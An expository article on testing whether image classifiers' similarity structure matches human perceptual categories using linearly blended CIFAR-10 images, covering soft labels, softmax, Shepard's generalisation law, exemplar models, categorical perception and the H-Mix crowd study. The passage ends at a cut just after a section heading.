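# Testing whether a model's similarity structure matches human perceptual categories with judgements on blended stimuli

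## What is compared when a person and a model judge the same blend?

A blended stimulus is an image, sound or other input built to lie between two categories. Psychologists use such stimuli to find where people draw the line between categories. Researchers can also give the same stimuli to an artificial neural network and check whether it divides the in-between cases as people do. A clear photograph of a cat is no use for this, because nearly everyone labels it "cat", as does a competent network, and their agreement doesn't show how either would label a less clear image.

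A blend can be made by averaging two photographs, such as one of a cat and one of a ship, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers (networks that sort images into a fixed set of categories). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. These numbers are averaged position by position, so where the cat picture has a red value of 200 and the ship picture 100, the blend has 150. The result looks like a double exposure. A person who sees it can say which of the ten categories it belongs to, and a classifier that receives it will produce a probability for each category.

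The question matters to interpretability, which tries to explain what trained models compute in terms people can follow. Anyone who says that a network "detects cats" is using a human word for a grouping of inputs the network has learned. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) states that this works only if the human and machine concepts that share a name have the same meaning, or nearly the same. If they do, "cat" describes the network's decisions and helps predict how it will treat cats it has not been tested on. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts instead from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and warns that using familiar words makes researchers likely to overestimate the similarity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures that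 neural networks with general intelligence have few or no vital concepts beyond human understanding. Blended stimuli can be used to check whether a particular word fits a particular model.

### Representations and similarity structure

A classifier passes its 3,072 input numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list at each layer is the model's representation of the image at that layer. The raw pixels are also a representation, but not a very helpful one, because shifting the cat a few pixels to the left changes many of the numbers even though the animal is the same. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used five kinds of representation of the CIFAR-10 photographs, ranging from raw pixels, through hand-designed descriptions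 of local features, to the final-layer activations of two trained classifiers.

A list of numbers also fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so any two images lie at some distance from each other. The pattern of these distances is the similarity structure. Suppose that in some layer a cat photograph lies 2 units from a dog photograph and 7 from a ship photograph, and the dog lies 6 from the ship. Two systems can share this pattern, with cat and dog close together and ship far from both, even if their coordinates differ in value and number. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this work, describes a common way to compare such patterns, called representational similarity analysis. The researcher tabulates the differences between all pairs of stimuli for each system, then correlates the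 two tables.

Psychologists cannot read off a person's coordinates in this way, so they infer them from behaviour. They may ask people how alike pairs of stimuli are and then look for an arrangement of points whose distances fit the answers, a technique called multidimensional scaling. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) credits the psychologist Roger Shepard with proposing that human representations can be recovered from similarity data. Unlike a distance in a model, which can be measured directly, a distance in a person's representation is therefore a hypothesis that accounts for what the person said.

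### The model's answer: softmax

The last layer of a classifier gives each category a raw score, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit for category i, qᵢ is the probability that comes out, and T is a "temperature", normally 1. With only three categories and logits of 3 for cat, 2 for ship and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Raise T to 2 and they flatten to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The order of the categories stays the same at every temperature. Only the spread changes.

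A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1. This is a problem with blends, because a classifier with ten categories has no output for "both" or "neither". Even when an image resembles nothing in the training data, the classifier divides the full probability among the ten categories. People use a model's "confidence" to mean only the probability it gives its top category. Calibration is a separate matter of whether, for example, the model is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7.

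The small probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers are worth keeping because their ratios provide some information about which categories it treats as alike. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network will hardly ever label a photograph of a BMW a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". Scoring the network's answer only as correct or incorrect discards this information.

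### The crowd's answer: soft labels

Each training image usually has a label for one category. With ten categories, the label for a cat photograph is a 1 for cat and a 0 for each of the other nine. Researchers call this a "one-hot" or "hard" label. A soft label spreads the total of 1 over several categories. Softmax outputs and the pooled answers of a crowd can both serve as soft labels.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected crowd labels of this sort for all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgements, with between 47 and 63 per image and an average of 51. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each sorted 200 photographs, 20 from every category, by clicking one of ten labels placed around the picture. They were told to be quick and accurate but had no time limit. An obvious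 image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these checks. The soft label for an image is the share of clicks that each category received. If 36 of 51 people click "cat" and 15 click "dog", the soft label is 0.71 for cat, 0.29 for dog and zero for the other eight categories.

The 0.71 measures agreement between participants rather than how sure each one was, because each participant gave a single click per image. The same numbers would come from 51 people who all wavered, or from 36 who were certain of the cat and 15 who were certain of the dog. To measure individual confidence, a study has to ask participants for it. The proportions also vary by chance. With 51 clicks, a category that half of all people would choose can easily come out anywhere between 0.36 and 0.64. Participants also did not see exactly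 what a network receives. Battleday and colleagues, who use the same data, explain that they enlarged the images to 160 by 160 pixels for human viewers.

To express how far a crowd agrees about an image, researchers use the entropy of its soft label:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of category i. Full agreement gives zero. With natural logarithms, an even split between two categories gives 0.69, the cat-and-dog label above gives 0.61, and an even spread over all ten categories gives the maximum, 2.30. The same formula applies to a model's softmax output, so it is possible to ask whether people and a model find the same images ambiguous. Entropy ignores the names of the categories, however. A half-and-half split between cat and dog has the same entropy as one between cat and ship, and a model can match people's entropy exactly while it divides its probability between a different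 pair.

CIFAR-10H contains only photographs, no blends. Its ambiguous images are ambiguous mostly because their low resolution removes details that would identify the object. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly for this reason, since people make too few errors on sharp photographs to provide a useful signal. A 50/50 average is ambiguous because it contains conflicting details from two objects. The soft labels of the two endpoints, the original cat and ship, therefore don't determine what the blend's soft label should be.

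### One coefficient for the image and the label

People who train classifiers do have a rule for labelling blends. It comes from a training method called mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced to make networks generalise better. The method takes two training images x₁ and x₂ with one-hot labels y₁ and y₂, and mixes the images and the labels in the same proportion:

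x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1, and the training program draws it at random for the blends it makes. A blend of the cat and the ship at λ = 0.5 has the label 0.5 cat, 0.5 ship and zero for the other eight categories. At λ = 0.75, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 ship.

Zhang and colleagues assume, as prior knowledge, that the label should change in proportion to the pixels. They defend this assumption by its simplicity, and argue that a network whose output changes linearly from one training example to the next will show fewer erratic swings in between. This argument is about how networks behave and doesn't depend on how the blends look to anyone.

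The two formulas need not share a coefficient, though. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) write λ_f for the share that goes into the image and λ_g for the share that goes into the label. Mixup assumes that λ_f = λ_g. As a claim about perception, this means that an image with three quarters of its pixel values from the cat looks three-quarters cat. Collins and colleagues tested this claim in two ways. They fixed the label at half and half and let participants pick the blend that fit it, and they fixed the blend and asked participants for the label.

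There were already reasons to doubt that human judgements would follow mixup's straight line. Peterson and colleagues object that mixup applies the same line to every pair of categories, so an image halfway between a cat and a dog gets the same kind of label as one halfway between a cat and a ship. Because the endpoints are one-hot, the label for a blend of a cat and a ship also can't reflect a slight resemblance to a frog. Work on categorical perception gives another reason to expect human judgements to depart from a straight line, since it finds that people tell stimuli apart more sharply across a category boundary than within a category.

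### Recipe, report and distance

Three quantities describe the same cat-and-ship image: the proportions of cat and ship in the blend, the category that people report, and the distances inside the model. Each can be expressed on a scale from "all cat" to "all ship", so it is easy to mistake one for another.

The experimenter set the mixing coefficient to 0.5, and it is the same whether a person or a model judges the blend. It gives the two images' pixel values equal weight but doesn't measure how much visible evidence each image contributes. In an average of a dark ship on a bright sea and a pale cat on a pale sofa, the hull may well stand out far more than the cat.

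People's reports are behaviour, and they are naturally compared with the model's softmax output, which is also an answer spread over named categories. If 40 of 50 people click "cat" for the blend, the report is 0.8 cat. The wording of the question matters, because a person can sensibly answer "a cat" to "What is this?" and "about half" to "How much of each picture went into it?" The first question is about the category, and the second is about the proportions of the blend.

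Distances depend on where the blend lies in a representation. In pixel space, it lies on the straight line between its endpoints, at the midpoint when λ = 0.5. Later layers are not linear, so the blend need not stay there. It might end up close to the cats, or off the line in a region that holds frogs or no training images.

Could one skip the distances and infer them from the reports? A small calculation shows the difficulty. In the categorisation models that Battleday and colleagues use, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and the chance of choosing a category is its similarity raised to a power γ, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the categories. Suppose there are only two categories, a distance D apart, and suppose the representation keeps perfect step with the recipe, so that the blend lies (1 − λ)D from the cat and λD from the ship. The predicted share of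 "cat" answers is then

p(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γD(2λ − 1)))

With γD = 4, this gives 0.50 at λ = 0.5, 0.88 at λ = 0.75 and 0.96 at λ = 0.9. The reports follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, even though the distances change linearly with λ. The curve's steepness depends as much on γ, which describes how strongly a difference in similarity affects the choice, as on D. In the softmax, 1/T plays the role of γ. The answers alone determine only the product γD.

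A person and a model can therefore give identical answers along a whole series of blends even when the distances behind those answers differ. Two systems with the same distances can also answer differently because one responds more decisively. Researchers need other evidence about the distances, which they can get by measuring them in the model's layers and by asking people how alike two blends look.

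## What can labels reveal about similarity?

The S-shaped curve for the cat-and-ship blends rested on the assumptions that perceived similarity falls off exponentially with distance and that people choose a category more often the more similar the blend is to it. Both assumptions come from psychologists who study generalisation and categorisation. They allow a researcher to infer distances from labels, but only partly.

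### Why similarity should fall off exponentially

Suppose someone eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Which other berries should they now avoid? Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization*, treated stimuli as points in a "psychological space". He reported that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another decays roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Written as a formula for similarity, the law is

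s = exp(−c·d)

where d is the distance, s is the similarity and c sets how fast similarity falls. Identical stimuli have a similarity of 1. With c = 1, similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.05 at a distance of 3.

Shepard and Kannappan summarise the explanation, which depends on what the learner doesn't know. The poisonous berries occupy some "consequential region" of the space. The learner knows that the first berry is inside this region, but not where the region is or how large it is.

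Suppose the space is a line and the region is an interval of length m that contains the first berry, with every such position equally likely. The interval also contains a second berry at distance d from the first with probability 1 − d/m, or zero if d is greater than m. An interval 4 units long includes a berry 1 unit away three times out of four, while one 1.25 units long includes it one time in five. Since the learner doesn't know m, they have to average over the possible lengths. If the lengths have the density μ²m·exp(−μm), the average is exactly exp(−μd), which is Shepard's law with μ in place of c. Other assumptions about the regions typically give a nearly exponential result.

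Most early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as geometric shapes, colours and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 ratings of how similar two pictures were from an earlier study, and collected 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people. These people read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme, then rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too.

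They used multidimensional scaling to recover distances from these judgements, then fitted curves to similarity against distance. The exponential curve's predictions correlated with the data at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise. For the similarity ratings, it did better than a straight line in all three sets of pictures. This good fit is evidence for the law because the scaling method assumes that similarity declines with distance but leaves the shape of the decline open. The exact formula remains uncertain, since a quadratic curve and a more flexible one largely overlapped with the exponential.

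The two questions also produced different similarities between pictures. Ratings of resemblance and judgements about the enzyme correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Researchers therefore have to choose which question should define the distance between two pictures.

Marjieh and colleagues showed people ordinary photographs, so applying the law to blends is an extrapolation. The law also describes how someone generalizes from a single example, but adults have seen many cats. Shepard and Kannappan predict that the curve changes shape as the learner finds out more about the region, so the law's curve may not fit adults' judgements of familiar categories like cats.

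### From similarity to a label

Similarity alone doesn't produce an answer, so the theory needs a rule for choosing. Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, also known as the generalized context model, supplies one. It assumes that people store the category members they have met as separate points in memory. Faced with a new picture, a person adds up its similarities to all the stored cats to get S_cat, does the same for the ships to get S_ship, and answers "cat" with probability

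P(cat) = S_cat / (S_cat + S_ship)

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* computes each similarity from a distance in a space of several dimensions. There are different ways to combine the differences along those dimensions, but with only one dimension, they all give the difference between the two positions.

A series of blends between two endpoints can serve as such a line. Put endpoint A at 0 and endpoint B at 1, store one example of each, and let x be the position at which a person perceives the blend. The distances to the endpoints are x and 1 − x, so

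P(A at x) = exp(−cx) / [exp(−cx) + exp(−c(1 − x))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−cx) gives

P(A at x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(1 − 2x)))

Because the endpoints are now 1 unit apart by definition, c covers both the fall-off of similarity and the distance between them.

If a person perceives a blend a quarter of the way from A to B, at x = 0.25, then with c = 4 its similarity is exp(−1) = 0.37 to A and exp(−3) = 0.05 to B, and the person answers "A" with probability 0.88. With c = 1, the similarities are 0.78 and 0.47, and the probability is 0.62. A plot of the probability of answering "A" along the series is called an identification curve. Its slope at the midpoint is −c/2, so a larger c means a more abrupt change from one label to the other.

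The value of c also affects the predicted labels for the unblended images. With c = 1, people would call the original cat photograph a ship 27 per cent of the time, although nobody calls a clear picture of a cat a ship. With c = 4, they would do so 2 per cent of the time.

In this simple case, people name A and B equally often at x = 0.5, which psychologists call the point of subjective equality. The result depends on having stored the same number of examples at each end. With n_A examples at A and n_B at B, the point moves to

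x = 0.5 + ln(n_A / n_B) / (2c)

If someone has stored twice as many cats as ships and c is 4, the point where they switch labels moves to 0.59. They would answer "cat" slightly more often than "ship" for a blend they perceive as a little nearer to the ship. So an off-centre switch between labels doesn't necessarily mean that the blend itself lies off centre.

### One curve, many geometries

The exponent γ from the earlier calculation, which describes how decisively people respond, is applied to each summed similarity before the comparison. With one stored example at each endpoint, cγ replaces c in the identification curve. Someone with c = 4 and γ = 1 therefore produces the same curve as someone with c = 2 and γ = 2, and collecting more labels along the series can't distinguish them. Their perceptions are still quite different, since the midpoint blend's similarity to the cat is 0.14 for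 the first person and 0.37 for the second.

c and γ are completely confounded only because each endpoint has a single stored example. With several examples at different distances, γ applies to a sum of exponentials, which isn't the same as changing c inside each one. A rich enough experiment can therefore separate them in principle. Psychologists still disagree about whether γ belongs in the model. *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype model?* (Myung, Pitt and Navarro, 2007) examines Smith and Minda's argument that γ makes the model needlessly complex and allows it to imitate its rival, in which people store one typical member of each category.

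The perceived position x is also unknown, and it may differ from the value given by the blend's proportions, x = 1 − λ. Suppose people answer "cat" 95 per cent of the time for a blend that is three-quarters cat. If x is 0.25, as the blend's proportions imply, cγ must be 5.9. If cγ is 4, x must be 0.13, which is much closer to the cat.

It would take hundreds of answers to the unblended photographs to choose between the two accounts. These answers could distinguish the accounts in principle, because at x = 0 the predicted share of "cat" answers depends only on cγ. But with endpoints this clear, both accounts predict fewer than one wrong answer among 50 people.

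The identification curve is exactly the same whether similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law, or follows a Gaussian. The Gaussian matters here because similarity between highly confusable stimuli, such as neighbouring blends in a fine series, sometimes seems to follow one. Nosofsky (1988) suggested that this happens because perceptual noise obscures the exponential when stimuli are that close. The Gaussian uses squared distance, so the comparison between endpoints depends on (1 − x)² − x². This simplifies to 1 − 2x, which is also what the exponential gives.

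A network's softmax has the same ambiguity. If every logit doubles and the temperature T rises from 1 to 2, the probabilities don't change. Engineers often adjust T after training to improve calibration, which makes the identification curve steeper or shallower without changing the representations. The likeness between the softmax and Nosofsky's model has a mathematical basis, since Nosofsky's model is closely related to kernel logistic regression, a machine-learning method that also turns similarities to stored examples into category probabilities (Jäkel et al., 2008).

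The logits also do not determine the distances between images in the representation. Multiplying one coordinate by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves every logit unchanged but moves some pairs of images much further apart.

People's similarity ratings can supply some of the information that labels leave out. Suppose people rate the similarity of cat and ship at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity of the halfway blend to each at 0.37. If the ratings follow Shepard's law, their negative logarithms are proportional to distances. Here these are about 2, 1 and 1, so the blend lies midway between cat and ship. If people instead rate the blend at only 0.20 to each, the two distances are about 1.6. Their sum is 3.2, which is more than the 2 units between cat and ship, so the blend lies off the line, somewhere that resembles neither endpoint much. People may sharpen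 their ratings, just as they sharpen their choices. Raising all ratings to the same power multiplies every logarithm by the same factor, so the absolute size of c remains unknown, but the ratios between distances stay the same.

### How two tasks came to define categorical perception

Psychologists were comparing labels with perceived differences long before Nosofsky's model. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues synthesised a series of syllables from /ba/ to /da/ by varying the second formant, a resonance of the vocal tract, in even steps at the start of the syllable. As Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) recount in *Categorical Perception*, American English speakers were better at telling a /ba/ from a /da/ than at telling two versions of /ba/ apart, even when the physical difference was equal.

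The evidence came from an identification task, in which listeners labelled each sound, and a discrimination task, in which they compared sounds without having to name them. Liberman used a discrimination task called ABX, in which listeners heard sounds A and B, then a third sound, X, and had to say which of the first two X matched.

A simpler example is voice onset time, the delay between when the lips open and when the vocal cords start vibrating. English /b/ has a delay near zero and /p/ a longer one, with a boundary at around 20 milliseconds. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes the classic pattern, in which listeners easily tell 10 from 30 milliseconds but have trouble telling 40 from 60, both of which they hear as /p/, even though each pair differs by 20 milliseconds.

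Such a peak at the boundary can arise even when the perceived distances are perfectly even. Imagine a listener who remembers only the label of each sound, guesses when A and B have the same label, and otherwise picks the one whose label matches that of X. If the listener labels A as /b/ with probability p₁ and B as /b/ with probability p₂, the chance of a correct ABX answer is

½[1 + (p₁ − p₂)²]

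On the identification curve with c = 4, the stimuli at x = 0 and x = 0.25 have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88, so this listener scores 51 per cent, hardly better than guessing. A pair with the same spacing but on either side of the boundary, at 0.375 and 0.625, has probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the listener scores 61 per cent. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the labels, without any stretching of the line between the stimuli.

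Researchers disagree on whether such a listener perceives categorically. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* gives a strict criterion under which perception is categorical when identification predicts discrimination, so the listener qualifies. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, requires a discrimination peak higher than the labels alone would predict, as well as extra perceptual distance across the boundary, so the listener fails. Both definitions share the usual meaning of categorical perception, which is that people discriminate stimuli that straddle a boundary better than equally spaced stimuli inside a category. Cacioli's separate requirement about distance is useful for models because their labels and distances can differ. In some of the language models he tested, distances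 widen at a category boundary even though the model can't label the categories.

In his 1987 book *Categorical Perception*, Stevan Harnad argued that categorisation is fundamental to cognition. By then, research on categorical perception had spread beyond speech to musical intervals and the colours between blue and green. Beale and Keil (1995) used computer morphs of familiar faces, including a series from Kennedy to Clinton. Viviani, Binda and Borsato (2007) studied newly learned faces, and other researchers have morphed familiar objects and three-dimensional shapes.

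Unlike a linear blend, which looks like a double exposure, a morph moves the features of one face towards those of the other, so the halfway picture is a plausible face. We therefore can't assume that a boundary found with morphs also applies to mixup images.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why discrimination should improve near a category boundary. A small change deep inside a category does not affect the label, but the same change near the boundary can reverse it. A perceptual system that has to sort stimuli efficiently should therefore represent the region around the boundary more finely.

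The perceptual magnet effect is people's poor discrimination around the most typical members of a category, as if the best example of a vowel drew its neighbours closer. *Internal structure of intonational categories* separates this effect from the boundary effect because the two seem to stem from different processes. To detect the magnet effect, researchers need a discrimination task and ratings of how good an example each sound is. In a series of blends, both effects would make the relation between λ and x nonlinear, so an S-shaped curve for mixup images could reflect either of them, or neither. The magnet effect also depends on having typical endpoints, and a cat photograph drawn at random from CIFAR-10 may be a poor example of a cat.

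### Steep curves from graded perception

In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues that categorical perception is largely an artefact of the tasks used to study it. In his view, fifty years of experiments have ruled out its strongest forms and given little strong evidence for any form. Listeners encode sounds continuously and keep the fine detail, which helps them process speech flexibly.

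The case against the discrimination results is that they may depend on memory. In an ABX trial, listeners have to remember two sounds while they hear the third, and a sound may fade from memory faster than its name, so they may compare names instead, like the imaginary listener above. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022), which McMurray co-wrote, reviews the evidence. Schouten and colleagues had compared several discrimination tasks on the same sounds. Listeners were better at telling apart sounds within a category when the task required less memory, and in the least demanding task discrimination was unrelated to the boundary. Roberson and colleagues found that the boundary peak for colour disappeared when people saw the colours side by side and had nothing to remember.

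Steep identification curves need a different explanation, because naming a single sound requires little memory. Apfelbaum and colleagues point to the forced choice between two answers. If a sound seems 60 per cent /b/-like, a listener who always picks the likelier label will answer /b/ every time, and the curve will look like a step even though perception was graded. A listener who matches answers to probabilities will say /b/ on 60 per cent of trials, which gives a shallow curve. The exponent γ covers the range between these strategies. The listener chooses /b/ 60 per cent of the time with γ = 1, about 88 per cent with γ = 5 and about 98 per cent with γ = 10. *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993) includes a deterministic exemplar model of this kind, with Nosofsky's original model as a special case.

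A shallow curve is no easier to interpret. It may come from graded perception combined with probability matching, or from a listener who hears every sound as a definite /b/ or /p/ but sometimes mishears the ones near the boundary. Young children have shallower forced-choice curves than older ones, apparently because of noise rather than because they hear finer gradations. When McMurray and colleagues tracked where children looked while listening, the younger ones were less sensitive to differences within a category.

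Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend separating these cases with a visual analogue scale, a line with /b/ at one end and /p/ at the other, on which the listener marks each sound. A person who hears a sound as 60 per cent /b/ can mark that point every time. Someone who hears it as a clear /b/ on 60 per cent of trials and a clear /p/ on the rest will put marks at both ends. If /p/ is scored as 0 and /b/ as 1, both people average 0.6, but the standard deviation of the marks is zero for the first and 0.49 for the second. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* makes the same distinction, so it analyses the spread of individual responses as well as the average curve.

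The scale has its own weaknesses. When Kong and Edwards tested adults twice, about a week apart, the extent to which people used the whole line correlated at only 0.48 between sessions. The evidence for validity is stronger, since people with more graded marks also showed larger effects of within-category differences in their eye movements and brain responses. But the line encourages people to report gradations whether or not they would matter to an ordinary decision. For example, someone who sees only a cat could still mark a blend at 0.6 because the ship's outline is a little fainter.

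Most researchers who give categories a larger role don't claim that listeners lose the detail. *Neural Decoding* describes a long-standing compromise in which people have both a continuous and a categorical mode of perception. *Dynamic acoustic-to-categorical representations of phonemes and prosody along ventral and dorsal speech streams* used magnetic recordings of brain activity and found that acoustic and categorical representations overlap in time and place rather than following one another.

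Others argue that categories are useful. Bidelman, Bernard and Skubic (2025), in *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”*, start from the need to treat variable stimuli as equivalent. *Continuous dynamics in behavior reveal interactions between perceptual warping in categorization and speech-in-noise perception* proposes that categories help listeners in noise, because a listener who has settled on a category can ignore much of the remaining variation. It cites experiments in which speech categories weakened only once the noise was louder than the speech. This is a reasonable argument for categories, but it doesn't justify the old inference that a steep curve means perception isn't graded. McMurray's objection to that inference still holds, and it applies to blended images as much as to syllables whenever people have to pick one label.

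### What a confidence rating adds

The choice rule also doesn't capture how well a blend fits either category. Suppose one blend lies 1 unit from both the cat and the ship, and another lies 5 units from both. With c = 1, the first has a similarity of 0.37 to each endpoint and the second has 0.007. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two similarities, so it predicts that people will answer "cat" half the time for both blends, even though the first looks half cat and half ship and people are only guessing about the second.

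Confidence can distinguish the two blends if it depends on total similarity, which is about 0.74 for the first and 0.013 for the second. In Nosofsky's work, a total of this kind determines how familiar an item seems. A softmax probability can't distinguish the blends, since it too depends only on comparisons between categories.

Collins and colleagues asked for the two things separately. For each blended image, participants estimated what combination of the two categories other people would say had gone into it, and how confident those people would be. The researchers then used the confidence ω to soften the label, through the quantity

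α = 50 × 0.0001^ω

which they used to move probability from the two endpoints towards an even spread over all the categories. In the usual form of such smoothing, one adds α to each category and rescales the total to 1. A half-cat, half-ship label with ω = 1 then keeps 0.48 on each endpoint. At ω = 0.5 each endpoint has 0.17 and every other category 0.08, and at ω = 0 the label is almost perfectly flat. Two blends with the same estimated proportions can thus end up with very different soft labels.

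Confidence ratings don't separate c from γ. If people base their confidence on how far one category outweighs the other, it depends on the same product, cγ, as the labels do. People also use confidence scales differently. In Collins and colleagues' study, the median rating changed by only 0.05 when participants saw an image again. Ratings can be consistent and still too high, however, and Collins and colleagues recommend allowing for miscalibration.

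The wording of the confidence question also matters. A person may be certain that a picture is half cat and half ship, and so have no confidence in either label alone. If the question is only "How sure are you?", one participant may rate their confidence in the mixture and another their confidence in the label. A low rating also doesn't show what else the person thought they saw. Someone who suspects a frog in the cat-and-ship blend can't report it on a slider that runs from cat to ship.

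## What do people report when shown linearly blended images?

People's reports about a blend depend on the kinds of answer the experimenter allows. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins and colleagues asked 70 people to choose the blend that looked half-and-half, 81 people to estimate the proportions of a blend, and eight people to name whatever they saw. All 159 lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and joined through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. The researchers published the answers as the H-Mix dataset.

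In every task, Collins and colleagues asked participants to predict what other people would say, because earlier work on eliciting judgements recommends this wording as a way to get more representative answers. The wording may also hide unusual perceptions. Someone who sees only a bird in a blend, but assumes that others would notice the cat, has a reason to move their answer towards the middle. In the first task, the promise of a bonus for matching other participants added to this incentive.

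### Choosing the halfway image

For the first task, the researchers took 249 pairs of photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and blended each pair at eleven mixing coefficients, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Participants read the names of the two categories, such as horse and airplane, and looked for the image that 100 other crowdworkers would be likely to rate as a 50 per cent mixture of the two. Forty-five participants saw one blend at a time and pressed keys to shift it toward one category or the other. The other 25 saw all eleven images at once, in shuffled order, and clicked on one.

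Someone using the keys could find the midpoint without looking at the pictures, by counting four presses from 0.1 to 0.5. The shuffled version prevents this. Collins and colleagues also suspected that people would stop near where they started, so 22 of those using the keys began at 0.1 and 23 at 0.9.

For a typical pair, the average choice was close to 0.5 with both interfaces. This agrees with mixup's label, but it is weak evidence, because someone clicking at random on eleven images spaced evenly around 0.5 would also average 0.5. Participants were more consistent than random clicking would be. On the last two trials, which repeated earlier ones, their choices changed by a median of 0.1, or one step, compared with 0.3 for random clicking.

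Participants may still have been finding the middle of a series. Both interfaces included the two unblended photographs, so a person could pick the image that looked equally different from both without deciding what it showed.

Individual choices often differed from 0.5. Collins and colleagues count a pair as highly relabelled if the chosen coefficient differs from 0.5 by at least 0.15. Of the 249 pairs, 101 were highly relabelled under at least one interface, but only nine were under every interface. The researchers take these nine as a sign that people's perception of some pairs really differs from the pixel proportions.

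It is unclear whether agreement on nine pairs is more than chance. Excluding repeats, each participant made 30 choices, for a total of 2,100, or about eight per pair. Only about three per pair came from the shuffled interface, and an average of three choices can easily land 0.15 away from the centre by chance. If there were two interfaces, keys and shuffled, and about 55 pairs were flagged with each, we would expect about twelve pairs to be flagged with both by chance, so nine is not surprising. If the two starting positions count as separate interfaces, we would expect only about one pair to be flagged with all three, and nine would be well above chance. In their conference talk, Collins and colleagues list two interface types, which favours the first reading. They also leave open whether the interfaces gave different results because of their design or because different people used them.

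### Estimating the proportions

The second task reversed the question by showing participants a single blend and the names of its two categories. They used sliders to give the proportions and the confidence they expected from other people. The 2,070 blends covered all 45 pairs of different CIFAR-10 categories, with 46 blends per pair, at mixing coefficients of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Participants judge the proportions in which the images were mixed rather than the category of the result, so their answers don't form an identification curve, but they do test mixup's assumption that the label should change in proportion to the pixels.

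When Collins and colleagues plotted the median report against the true coefficient, the points formed a rough S-shape that passed close to 0.5 in the middle. But the quartiles were far apart, and some individual blends had very different averages. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 0.99 bird, and an even blend of an automobile and a bird to be 0.87 automobile. They judged a blend of 0.25 dog and 0.75 airplane to be 0.42 dog, which shifted it towards the middle instead of towards an endpoint.

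The researchers picked these three blends to illustrate the discrepancies, and few people judged each one. The 81 participants each judged just under 60 different blends, so each blend got about 2.3 judgements on average, and some got only two. If two people judged the blend of bird and cat, both must have put the bird at 0.98 or higher to reach an average of 0.99. They probably didn't both misread the slider, because the order of the category names varied between participants. With so few judgements, though, it's still possible that other people would have seen the cat.

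Participants gave similar answers when they saw the same blend twice. Collins and colleagues showed each participant the blends from trials 15 and 20 again at the end, roughly six minutes later, and the median change in the estimated proportion was 0.03. Careless use of the slider is therefore a poor explanation for the wide quartiles. The variation must come from differences between pictures or between people, but two judges per picture are too few to tell which. Averaging can also hide disagreement between judges. If two judges answer 0.9 and 0.1 for an even blend, their average is 0.5, which matches the mixup label exactly.

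Averaging over pictures can hide just as much. If the bird dominated completely in half of the even bird-cat blends and the cat in the other half, the overall average would be 0.5, although nobody had seen a balanced mixture. So the agreement at 0.5 is weak evidence of what people see in any particular blend.

The curves vary between category pairs. Many but not all bend away from mixup's straight line, and a few are not monotonic, meaning that at some point adding more of the first picture lowers its reported share. Each curve is based on little data, on average about twelve blends at a coefficient of 0.5 and nine at each of the others. For 1,260 of the 2,070 blends, the researchers used each pair of photographs at only one coefficient, so a curve for birds and cats partly compares different birds and cats. One odd photograph can bend a curve, and Collins and colleagues warn users of the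 dataset about this.

### Is the S-shape a sign of categorical perception?

Collins and colleagues describe the S-shape as consistent with earlier research on categorical perception. Their participants could report any proportion on a slider, which avoids the forced choice that can make graded perception look abrupt.

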